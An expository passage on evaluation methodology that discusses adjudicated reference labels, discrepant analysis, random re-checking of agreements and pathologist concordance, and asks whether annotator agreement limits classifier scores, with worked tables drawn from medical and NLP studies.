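Radiologists overlook subtle fractures but rarely report ones that aren't there, so one positive answer is good evidence of a fracture, and accepting it worked as well as having the readers discuss the case. The same rule did not work for opaque areas, where readers see the same patch but disagree about what to call it. The table shows only how reproducible the labels are, because Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check which ones were correct.

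### Adjudication

The radiologists who read the chest X-rays discussed disagreements within each panel through anonymous written comments, so a senior colleague could not dominate. They settled 88% of the disagreements within two rounds. Even after these discussions, the second panel reported 25 to 66 more positive X-rays than the first for every finding except fractures. On one X-ray, the panels reached opposite conclusions about a collapsed lung.

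An early and influential comparison of votes with adjudication is by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which doctors grade from photographs of the eye. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Their final grades put 210 photographs in the category "moderate or worse". Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions also graded the photographs, as did Google's algorithm. Against the adjudicated grades, they scored as follows:

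| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single retina specialists, before discussion | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Algorithm | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Majority voting found many of the cases that single graders missed. The ophthalmologists' majority found 84% of cases, close to the 85% or so expected if they had missed cases independently. But even the specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 cases, which the specialists recognised only after discussing them. The ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. Most often, they had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%), or had disagreed with the specialists about whether a mark was only a camera artefact (20%).

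The choice of reference also changed how much the algorithm appeared to improve. Its AUC for moderate or worse disease was as follows:

| Reference | Earlier version | Same version, sharper images | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The earlier version had a higher AUC against the majority vote than against the adjudicated grades. If the adjudicated grades are right, independent errors in the vote could only have lowered the AUC measured against it, so the earlier version probably missed some of the same faint cases as the majority. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but seemed to add only about one percentage point against the vote. An evaluator using the vote would have underestimated this improvement, which helped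 the algorithm detect small lesions.

Adjudication has its own limits. The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so a case that all three had missed stayed "healthy" in the reference. They also tightened the definitions of the grades as they went, and said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Adjudication is also slow. Krause and colleagues adjudicated about 3,700 photographs for tuning the algorithm, but none of the 1.6 million used to train it.

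### Reviewing the labels that a model disputes

Reviewers can check whether an existing label fits, as the volunteers who audited RVL-CDIP did. This is quick, but reviewers can easily accept a wrong label that seems plausible. In blind re-annotation, they label the item without seeing the existing label. Doing this for a whole dataset is expensive, so many researchers first use a model to pick out suspicious labels.

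Nahum and colleagues tried this on 160 test items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark about factual consistency. They gave every item to GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two language models from 2023, with four differently worded prompts each, and averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then labelled 222 items on which the models and the original labels disagreed. They worked in random order, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They agreed on 75.7% of the items, with a kappa of 0.49. After discussing the rest, they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.85. About 69% of the changes made in discussion were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had spotted a contradiction that the other had missed. The kappa of 0.49 probably understates how well the experts would agree on ordinary items, because they labelled only disputed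 ones.

| Dataset | Task | Models disagree with label | Label wrong, according to the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The experts upheld the original label on more than half of the disputed items. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would therefore have added more errors than it removed. When the models assigned their answer a probability above 95%, however, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

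The researchers then scored nine models on the original and the corrected labels, and ranked them by AUC:

| Model | Rank, original | Rank, corrected | AUC, original | AUC, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa-v3, pre-trained on similar tasks | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| PaLM 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
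| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 9 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

All the language models that answered without special training improved. One version of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second place to eighth. It had trained on other items from the same four datasets, so it had learned from the same kinds of wrong label. Of the items whose labels the experts changed, 58% were consistent after correction, but this version labelled only 36% consistent, about the same share as on other items. Faulty training labels can't be the whole explanation, because the other version of DeBERTa-v3 had the same training and hardly changed. The fall is also smaller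 by F1, from second place to sixth.

### Errors that nobody re-checks

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. With this common shortcut, reviewers never see the items on which the models and the label agree but are both wrong.

The classifier in the running example makes 55 errors, and 28 of the labels are wrong. Suppose the classifier and the label are both wrong on 20 items, of which 8 are positive items marked negative and 12 are negative items marked positive. They then disagree on 43 items. If reviewers who make no mistakes check all 43, they correct 8 labels and confirm 35 of the classifier's errors.

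| Measure | Original labels | After a perfect re-check of the 43 | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The reviewers have corrected 8 labels and made none worse, yet every measure is now further from the truth. Scoring against the original labels counted 20 shared errors as correct and 8 of the classifier's correct answers as errors. The re-check fixed the scoring of those 8 answers but still counts the 20 shared errors as correct.

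The shortcut brings measured accuracy closer to the truth only if the classifier repeats fewer than a third of the label errors. If the labels have η errors and the classifier repeats b of them, the original labels misstate its number of errors by η − 2b, and the re-checked labels understate it by b. If the errors are independent, the classifier in the running example repeats about 2 of the 28 label errors. Re-checking then gives an accuracy of 94.7%, much closer to the truth than the 92.1% measured against the original labels.

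The shortcut also favours the model that picks the items. With two classes, each corrected label changes to that model's answer, so it gains a point. Any other model gains a point if it gave the same answer and loses one if it didn't. The picking model's lead over a rival can therefore never shrink, even if the rival is right on items that nobody re-checked. In Nahum and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 picked the items and rose by two and three places. GPT-4o's F1 improved nearly as much even though it didn't pick any items, but it may well make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

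The overstatement there is probably modest. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together agreed with the original label on about 72% of items. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the pair's true accuracy would be about 3.6 percentage points below the corrected figure, and most of the improvement would remain. The estimates that 6% to 21% of labels were wrong are also minimums for the samples, assuming the experts were right.

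Reviewers also make mistakes. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates two people labelling 100 documents and a third settling their disagreements, all with 80% accuracy. It then scores one program that is slightly better than the people and one that is slightly worse. The worse program's true recall was 0.77. Its measured recall was 0.63 against the human labels, 0.79 after a perfect re-check of the cases where the program and the labels disagreed, and 0.80 after a re-check by a fourth person with 80% accuracy.

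A single run with 100 documents leaves a lot to chance, but the average accuracy for this set-up follows from the probabilities:

| | Better program | Worse program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| Against the human labels | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| After a perfect re-check of disagreements | 85.7% | 78.5% |
| After a re-check by another person with 80% accuracy | 86.8% | 81.2% |

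The imperfect reviewer makes the bias worse, because some of their mistakes replace a correct label with the program's wrong answer, while nobody reviews the items where the program and the label already agree. Each person in the simulation is 80% accurate, yet the program that is less accurate than a person scores above 80%. All the errors in the simulation are independent, so shared errors would inflate the score further.

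### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about the same shortcut, called "discrepant analysis", in the 1990s. New tests for chlamydia, which copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect, seemed to find infections that the usual reference, a bacterial culture, had missed. Researchers therefore gave a further test to people with a positive DNA test and a negative culture, and counted them as infected if it was positive. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards even if the further test is perfect.

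An invented example shows why the method had defenders. Among 1,000 people, 100 are infected. The culture finds 70 of them and is never falsely positive. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the culture's. It is positive for 36 people with a negative culture, of whom 27 are infected:

| | Against the culture | After a perfect retest of the 36 | True |
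| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 92.8% | 90% |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 99.0% | 99% |

Retesting corrects the specificity but introduces an error into the sensitivity, which was already right, because both tests miss the same 3 infected people, who are therefore never retested. If both tests had trouble with the same mild infections and missed 8 people instead of 3, the estimated sensitivity would be 97.8%.

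*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) defended discrepant analysis for estimating specificity, finding the bias small and generally less than with culture alone. It also found that the sensitivity estimate depends critically on the culture's specificity. In its example, a culture that gives false positives in 1% of healthy people would lower the sensitivity estimate from 92.8% to 85%, because researchers don't retest people with a positive culture and a negative new test. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias is usually upward and that its size is predictable.

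Hadgu's reply, *Discrepant analysis*, rejects the defence of the specificity estimate and argues from a published example that the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity can be too high by a clinically important amount. It also objects on principle to letting a new test help decide who is ill. Hiding the new test's result from the people who retest doesn't answer this objection, because the result has already determined who is retested.

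Both sides were partly right about the numbers. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the retested estimates are always higher than the original ones, but either can be closer to the truth. An evaluator can't tell which from the disagreements alone. Later guidance mostly supports Hadgu's position. FDA's guidance has an appendix on the problems of discrepant resolution, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it. Researchers can still investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports what further tests showed about the disputed samples, but calculates the panel's performance from the original comparison.

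### Re-checking a random sample of the agreements

The remedy is to re-check some of the items on which the classifier and the label agree, an idea that Hawkins and colleagues credit to a 1998 proposal by Meier. They show how to calculate the result, using an invented study of 3,000 samples. A perfect test re-checks 200 randomly chosen samples from each cell of the two-by-two table:

| New test / reference | Samples | Re-checked | Truly positive among them | Estimated positives in the whole cell |
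| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 1,710 |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 240 |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 30 |
| Negative / negative | 400 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 60 |

The last column multiplies the share of positives found in each cell's re-check by the size of the cell, so that each cell gets its proper weight. The new test's sensitivity is then (1,710 + 240)/2,040, or 95.6%. Pooling the 800 re-checked samples without weighting would give 270/330, or 82%, because disagreements are over-represented among them. The original comparison gives 90%, and re-checking only the disagreements would give 98.6%.

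The weighted estimate does not assume that the errors are independent, and it needs fewer runs of the perfect test. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that running the perfect test on a random selection would take about 1,450 samples to reach the same precision.

The method is harder to use when positives are rare. In the running example with 20 shared errors, the classifier and the label are both positive for 100 items and both negative for 857. An evaluator could re-check all 43 disagreements, all 100 shared positives and 200 of the shared negatives, 343 items in total. The 857 shared negatives contain 8 missed positives, so the sample of 200 should contain about 2. Each sampled item represents 4.3 shared negatives. If the sample contains exactly 2 missed positives, the estimated sensitivity is 0.89, close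 to the true 0.90. If it contains 1 or 3, the estimate is 0.93 or 0.86. Precision is exact in this design because the evaluator checks every item that the classifier marks as positive.

The reviewers must also be much more accurate than the original annotators. If they wrongly call 2% of negative items positive, as the original annotators did, they would find about 17 false "missed positives" among the 857 shared negatives, about twice the 8 real ones. Every apparent missed positive is therefore worth adjudicating. Mixing agreements and disagreements in random order, without showing either answer, also keeps reviewers from knowing which items are in dispute.

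Adjudicating the items on which two classifiers disagree with each other is enough to show which is more accurate. Their disagreements with the label are not needed for this. Where both classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an updated model with its predecessor after adjudicating only 307 of 4,302 episodes. It estimates the new model's specificity at 87.5% (confidence interval 83.9% to 92.0%), against 88.9% (86.2% to 91.2%) in a separate validation. The first interval is wider because the estimate of a single model's specificity also depends on other uncertain inputs.

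## Judging human experts against a reference

Evaluators can score people against reference labels the same way they score programs. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested 115 American pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. Each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one glass slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. Three internationally known breast specialists set the reference by diagnosing all 240 cases independently, then adjudicating their disagreements.

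The four possible diagnoses run from mild to severe. "Benign" here means harmless tissue without atypia. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of cancer later. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them, and in invasive cancer they have. The pathologists' diagnoses compare with the panel's as follows:

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologist: benign | Pathologist: atypia | Pathologist: DCIS | Pathologist: invasive | Total |
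| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 1,803 | 200 | 46 | 21 | 2,070 |
| Atypia | 719 | 990 | 353 | 8 | 2,070 |
| DCIS | 133 | 146 | 1,764 | 54 | 2,097 |
| Invasive | 3 | 0 | 23 | 637 | 663 |
| Total | 2,658 | 1,336 | 2,186 | 720 | 6,900 |

The pathologists matched the panel on 5,194 readings, or 75.3%.

### What F1 and kappa add

Elmore and colleagues report agreement separately for each diagnosis, as the share of the panel's cases that the pathologists placed in the same category. This is recall, or positive percent agreement. The columns of the table also give precision, and so F1:

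| Diagnosis | Agreement (recall) | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invasive | 96% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Benign | 87% | 68% | 0.76 |
| DCIS | 84% | 81% | 0.82 |
| Atypia | 48% | 74% | 0.58 |

The pathologists had slightly higher recall on benign tissue than on DCIS. Their F1 was lower for benign tissue, however, because they called it benign in 719 readings of cases the panel had labeled atypia, which reduced precision. The low F1 for atypia comes mostly from low recall. The pathologists diagnosed atypia only 1,336 times, against the panel's 2,070.

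Cohen's kappa for the whole table is 0.66, with 28% agreement expected by chance. Kappa adds little here because no diagnosis dominates the test set, and it does not show that the disagreement is concentrated in one category. Of the 1,706 mismatches, 1,426 (84%) involve a case that either the panel or the pathologist called atypia.

All these figures depend on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test set, but makes up 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* describes a later analysis in which Elmore and colleagues combined the same readings with the mix of diagnoses among American women in their fifties. Overall agreement rises to 92.3%, because most biopsies are benign. But the panel would confirm about 38% of the pathologists' atypia diagnoses, compared with 74% in the test set. If recall stays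 at 48%, F1 for atypia falls to about 0.42. When pathologists disagreed with the panel in the test set, they more often chose a milder diagnosis. With the realistic mix, 4.6% of readings are more severe than the panel's diagnosis and 3.2% are milder.

### What the 25% disagreement means

The pathologists may have made mistakes. Those who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel on 80% of readings, against 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Practice should not make much difference if the mismatches were only a matter of taste. However, pathologists with a main post at an academic centre also matched the panel more often than those with no academic affiliation (81% against 74%). The academic pathologists may be more skilled, or may have learned the same conventions as the panel. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient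 outcomes better than the participants' do.

The panel may also have been wrong. Its three members independently gave the same diagnosis in 180 of the 240 cases, and 650 of their 720 initial diagnoses (90.3%) matched the final consensus, leaving 70 that did not. In each of the other 60 cases, at least one member's initial diagnosis must have differed from the consensus. If the panel never changed a unanimous diagnosis, all 70 mismatches fall in those 60 cases, so the consensus in 5 to 10 of them was a diagnosis that at most one member had given at first. One of these was a case of DCIS with a tiny area of invasion, which two of the three specialists initially missed.

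Elmore and colleagues checked how much the panel's choices affected the results. In 17 cases, the panel had not been unanimous and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis as the reference for these cases, or excluding them, changed the results little. But the swap could not have raised agreement by more than about seven percentage points, since 17 cases are 7% of the total. The check also leaves out any case where all three specialists made the same mistake.

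Unclear categories are a third explanation. The panel gave one slide the reference diagnosis of atypia. Of the 27 pathologists who read it, 9 called it benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS. No reference diagnosis could have matched more than 13 of them, so a better panel would not remove this disagreement. The panel's members had the same difficulty. *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) analysed transcripts of 16 hours of their meetings. The causes that lay with the pathologists were mostly differences of opinion about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia. Other disagreements came from poor slides, or from errors in sorting written diagnoses into categories.

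The direction of the mismatches also suggests that the pathologists and the panel drew the line between benign and atypia in different places. The pathologists called 35% of the panel's atypia cases benign, but only 10% of its benign cases atypia. Overlooking a small abnormal area would produce the same pattern, though, so we can't tell from this whether the cause was unclear categories or mistakes. Merging the categories into two, benign with atypia and DCIS with invasive cancer, raises agreement to 89.7% and kappa to 0.79. Matching is always easier with fewer categories, but kappa allows for much of that.

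Finally, one slide may not hold enough information. In practice, pathologists usually look at several slides per biopsy, and they can order special stains or ask a colleague. The participants said they would have wanted a second opinion on 2,451 readings. They matched the panel on 63% of these and 82% of the rest, so more than half of all the mismatches came from readings that would not have been final in a clinic. The panel worked from the same study slides, but one of its members had already seen all the original slides, according to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*.

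The published tables don't show how much of the 25% each of these explanations accounts for. Mistakes plausibly explain the 26 out of 663 readings of invasive cases in which a pathologist gave a milder diagnosis, since a closer look can usually settle whether cells have spread. All of the explanations probably contribute to the disagreements over atypia.

### When the reference annotator labels the same items again

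An easy way to test any reference for self-consistency is to have whoever made it label some items again without seeing the first labels. If each item has exactly one right answer, at least one label is wrong whenever the two differ. The average error rate over the two passes is therefore at least half the share of labels that changed.

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, ran this test on a set of webcam pictures of Mount Fuji. The categories describe a traveller's view of the mountain as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the researchers labelled 2,010 pictures in May 2025 as the reference for other labellers. Three months later, the same person relabelled 232 of them and changed 54% of the labels. If each picture has one right category, at least 27% of the labels those 232 pictures received across the two rounds must have been wrong.

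The figure overstates how inconsistent the annotator was. The annotator gave only 161 of the 232 pictures a visibility category both times. The later scheme added a category for unusable pictures, which probably accounts for most of the other 71. If the figure includes those 71 as changes, the annotator changed about a third of the labels on the remaining 161. The annotator was much more consistent in separating good views (perfect or clear) from poor ones, with 89% of the 161 staying in the same group.

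The other labellers showed the same pattern, matching the reference exactly on 49.1% of votes and on 90.2% after grouping into good and poor. They also differed from it in a consistent direction, calling 59% of its "cloudy" pictures "obscured" and only 21% "cloudy". Bible and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose categories no finer than the measured agreement supports, and that agreement with this reference shows "consistency, not correctness".

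Low self-consistency is stronger evidence that a reference is bad than high self-consistency is that it is good, because an annotator can make the same mistakes every time. In the running example, 28 of the 1,000 reference labels are wrong. If one annotator made these errors at random, with the same error rates on each pass, about 53 labels would change on a second pass. If the annotator missed the same 10 positives and raised the same 18 false alarms every time, none would change.

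A classifier can match an annotator's labels more often than the annotator does on a second pass. With random errors, the annotator's second pass matches the first on 94.7% of items, but a perfect classifier matches the first pass on 97.2%, because it adds no errors of its own.

With training, people can be much more consistent. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists from around the world judged 15 tissue samples twice for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. They repeated their own answer 95.9% of the time when deciding whether the protein level reached 1%, and 91.4% of the time for a cut-off of 50%. When a pathologist's two answers differed, one of them had to be wrong, so at least 2% of the answers were wrong at the first cut-off and 4% at the second. The second reading took place on the second day of the training, so some pathologists may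 have remembered their first answers, and a three-month gap is a harder test. For atypia, *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier reading of the same case.

### Leaving the scored expert out

The panel members in the breast study matched the consensus on 90.3% of cases, while the other pathologists matched it on 75.3%. Part of this gap comes from incorporation bias, because each panel member's own opinion went into the consensus.

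The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a majority vote of three people who judge yes-or-no items, with equal skill and independent errors. A panel member disagrees with the majority only when the other two both disagree with them. An outsider of the same skill has no such protection:

| Accuracy of each person | Panel member matches the majority | Equally skilled outsider matches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
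| 90% | 91% | 88% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 75% | 50% |

If three people label cases by tossing coins and their majority vote becomes the reference, each will seem to be right three quarters of the time. This advantage shrinks as panels grow, because each vote counts for less. Discussion can increase it if a persuasive member convinces the others of a wrong answer.

The remedy is to score each expert only against other people. On a panel of three, the other two may disagree, so the simplest method is to compare the expert with each of them separately and average the results. For the breast panel, the result can be estimated closely from the published counts. Every pair of specialists agreed on the 180 unanimous cases, and one pair in three agreed on each case with a two-to-one split. At most 10 cases can have had three different diagnoses, where no pair agreed. So two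 specialists picked at random agreed on 82% or 83% of the cases, well below the 90.3% that each scored against their joint verdict.

This is not directly comparable with the pathologists' 75.3%, because a single specialist is a noisier reference than three who have discussed the cases. A fair comparison would score both groups against the same specialists, leaving out any specialist being scored. Resnick and colleagues repeatedly split the raters at random into an evaluation group, which supplies the reference, and a benchmark group, whose answers they score, so no rater is scored against a reference that includes their own answers.

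### Wrong labels and contested labels

A label is wrong if the people who gave it would withdraw it after a better look. It is contested if competent people keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence and hearing each other's reasons. The two specialists who missed the tiny invasion gave wrong labels, and both accepted the correction.

El Sheikh and colleagues studied contested cases. Thirteen breast specialists from the UK and Ireland decided whether atypia was present in ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. Their overall agreement was 64%, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.22. They then held two meetings to discuss the cases, although not everyone attended. Agreement rose to 77% and kappa to 0.6. Some of the votes were:

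| Case | Before: atypia / no atypia | After: atypia / no atypia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 0 |
| 9 | 11 / 2 | 11 / 0 |
| 7 | 10 / 3 | 3 / 6 |
| 4 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| 10 | 7 / 6 | 5 / 4 |

Discussion settled cases 5 and 9, reversed a clear majority in case 7, and left case 10 as divided as before. Some participants took disordered cell alignment as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign of its absence, so looking harder at the slide would not have helped them agree. In another case, the specialists lacked information and split 8 to 3. After extra staining showed abnormal growth, they agreed on atypia.

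The researchers did not try to decide who was right. They could not have told from the women's later health either, because all ten had a harmless result at the next procedure and a normal mammogram a year later. Atypia is a marker of risk, so long follow-up of many women could show which definition predicts cancer best, but not whether any one woman's label was correct. These cases were also unusually hard. El Sheikh and colleagues cite estimates that such cases make up 4% of one collection of biopsies and 16% of another.

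Correcting a wrong label makes an expert's score more accurate, but changing a contested label only changes whose opinion the expert has to match.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the reference when human raters disagree. The choice depends on whether each item has an objectively correct answer, known or not, and whether all mistakes are equally bad. They are not if misjudging an obvious item is worse than misjudging a borderline one.

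| | Every mistake costs the same | Mistakes on obvious items cost more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is an objective answer | Score against the true labels. If nobody has them, no method is justified in general | Score against one rater at a time |
| There is no objective answer | Score against one rater at a time | Score against one rater at a time |

How serious an error is depends on who is affected. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may face more legal trouble over a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than over one that 60% would have.

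Scoring against one rater at a time means calculating accuracy or F1 against each rater's labels and averaging the results. The reasoning is that if opinions legitimately differ, a good answer is one that a randomly chosen person is likely to share. A majority vote distorts this because it discards the size of the majority. Suppose that 60% of people would call each comment in a set abusive. A program that calls them all abusive agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It scores 65% on average against the majority of 3 raters and 75% against the majority of 11. As the panel grows, its score approaches 100%, although 40% of people still disagree with it.

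The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that everyone finds the same 200 of 1,000 comments abusive, and 40% of people find each of the other 800 abusive. A program that removes everything agrees with a random person on 52% of the comments, and one that removes nothing agrees on 48%. If the reference is instead the majority vote of three raters, the first program agrees with it on 48% of the comments and the second on 52%.

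On the breast slide with 9 benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS readings, a pathologist who said "atypia" scores 100% against the panel and the others score 0%. Scored against each of the other 26 readers in turn, "atypia" averages 12/26, or 46%, "benign" 31% and "DCIS" 15%. Nobody can score well on such an item, so a low average may reflect the items rather than the experts, and it means little until it is compared with other people's scores on the same items. The raters must also represent the population whose opinion matters, and specialists from one hospital are a poor sample of pathologists.

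Resnick and colleagues make no recommendation for cases where the answer is objective, errors do equal harm on easy and difficult items, and true labels are unavailable, because neither single raters nor panels are reliable there. They think such cases are uncommon, because an answer that nobody can observe is usually subjective. Medicine may be an exception. Whether a biopsy contains invasive cancer is a fact, a misreading does the patient the same harm however difficult the slide was, and often nobody does another test after the pathologist's reading.

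### The case for a consensus label

Supporters of a consensus label can point to the tiny invasion, which only one of the three specialists had found before the discussion. A pathologist who also found it would have matched one specialist, while one who missed it would have matched two. Averaging over raters treats each answer as a valid opinion, so it rewards a common oversight. It also treats slips in filling out a form as valid opinions, and such slips caused some of the panel's disagreements. Earlier studies of adjudication found similar benefits. For example, retina specialists recognised faint cases only after discussing them.

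Patients and doctors also need one diagnosis. In the UK, a woman whose biopsy shows no atypia returns to routine screening. If it shows the type of atypia that El Sheikh and colleagues studied, she has a second procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years. If she knew only that 60% of pathologists would see atypia, she wouldn't know which of these to do. A consensus also gives trainees a standard to learn from, and participants in the American study received feedback on how their diagnoses compared with the panel's.

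Allison and colleagues report that the panel assigned a consensus diagnosis in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the panel met in order to produce one. The British and Irish specialists, who didn't have to agree, were still split 5 to 4 on one case after two meetings. Elmore and colleagues write of these borderline conditions that "there is not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis", although their study scores every reading as a match or a mismatch.

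For breast biopsies, whether to score against a consensus or against individual readers probably depends on the diagnosis. A consensus is the stronger reference for invasive cancer, where discussion uncovers things that people overlooked. For atypia, the panel's label is one defensible opinion among several, so scoring against individual readers better reflects the disagreement. If researchers publish every rater's first answer alongside the consensus, others can calculate both scores.

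## Comparing a classifier with human experts

A developer who wants a classifier to take over work from people needs to know whether it makes fewer mistakes than they do. The comparison is fair only if the classifier and the experts label the same items and the evaluator scores both against the same reference with the same measure. Published comparisons often fail on one of these points.

*Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) reports that GPT-4 got an F1 of 0.55 for spotting moral values in text, and that the human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. F1 and kappa are different scales, so these numbers don't show whether GPT-4 did better or worse than a person.

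In a competition on medical coding, the task of assigning diagnosis codes to clinical documents, the reference labels were the majority vote of three annotators, which made it hard to compare the programs fairly with humans. According to *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, the first annotator's F1 on the test documents was 0.85 against the majority, but only 0.76 and 0.67 against the other two annotators, because the majority included the first annotator's own vote. The competing programs had a different advantage, since they could learn the majority's habits from the training data, while the annotators never saw the majority's codes. A fairer human score would come from a fourth annotator who could study the majority's codes but had no vote on them.

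An evaluator can meet all these conditions and still favour the classifier or expert that makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose three annotators label 100 items with two possible answers. All three are right on 85 items. Each of the other 15 misleads two of the three, and each annotator is wrong on 10 of them. The majority vote is wrong on all 15.

| | True accuracy | Score against the majority label | Average score against one annotator at a time |
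| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each annotator | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| A perfect classifier | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| A classifier that always gives the majority answer | 85% | 100% | 95% |

The perfect classifier scores below the annotators against the majority label because it is right on the trap cases, where the majority is wrong. The imitator scores highest despite being less accurate than any annotator. Scoring against one annotator at a time removes the annotators' advantage of having voted on the reference, but the imitator still scores highest. Such traps are plausible, because in Krause and colleagues' study the majority vote of eye specialists missed cases that the same specialists recognised after discussion.

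### Does agreement between annotators cap a classifier's score?

Many researchers treat the agreement between human annotators as the highest score a classifier can reach. They reason that if two people give the same answer on only 82% of items, a classifier can't be expected to match either person more often. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a study of classifiers that judge the mood of tweets, made a version of this idea its main hypothesis. On three datasets the classifiers' scores came close to the annotators' agreement, and the study concluded that these classifiers were approaching their limit.

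Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, and none of them cites a source. A professional literature search service found no source either. The searches found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the annotators' agreement. In one of these papers, programs detected lies in data from real trials, a task at which people do only slightly better than chance.

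Boguslav and Cohen argue that these 20 cases are not due to chance, because the systems' scores correlated with the annotators' agreement (rank correlation 0.81). This is weak evidence, since easy tasks raise both numbers, and selecting only systems that beat the annotators' agreement would produce some correlation by itself.

Simple arithmetic is enough to refute the idea. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time, there are two possible answers, and all errors are independent. Angluin and Laird's formula then gives a classifier's expected agreement with an annotator:

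| Classifier's true accuracy | Agreement with an annotator |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

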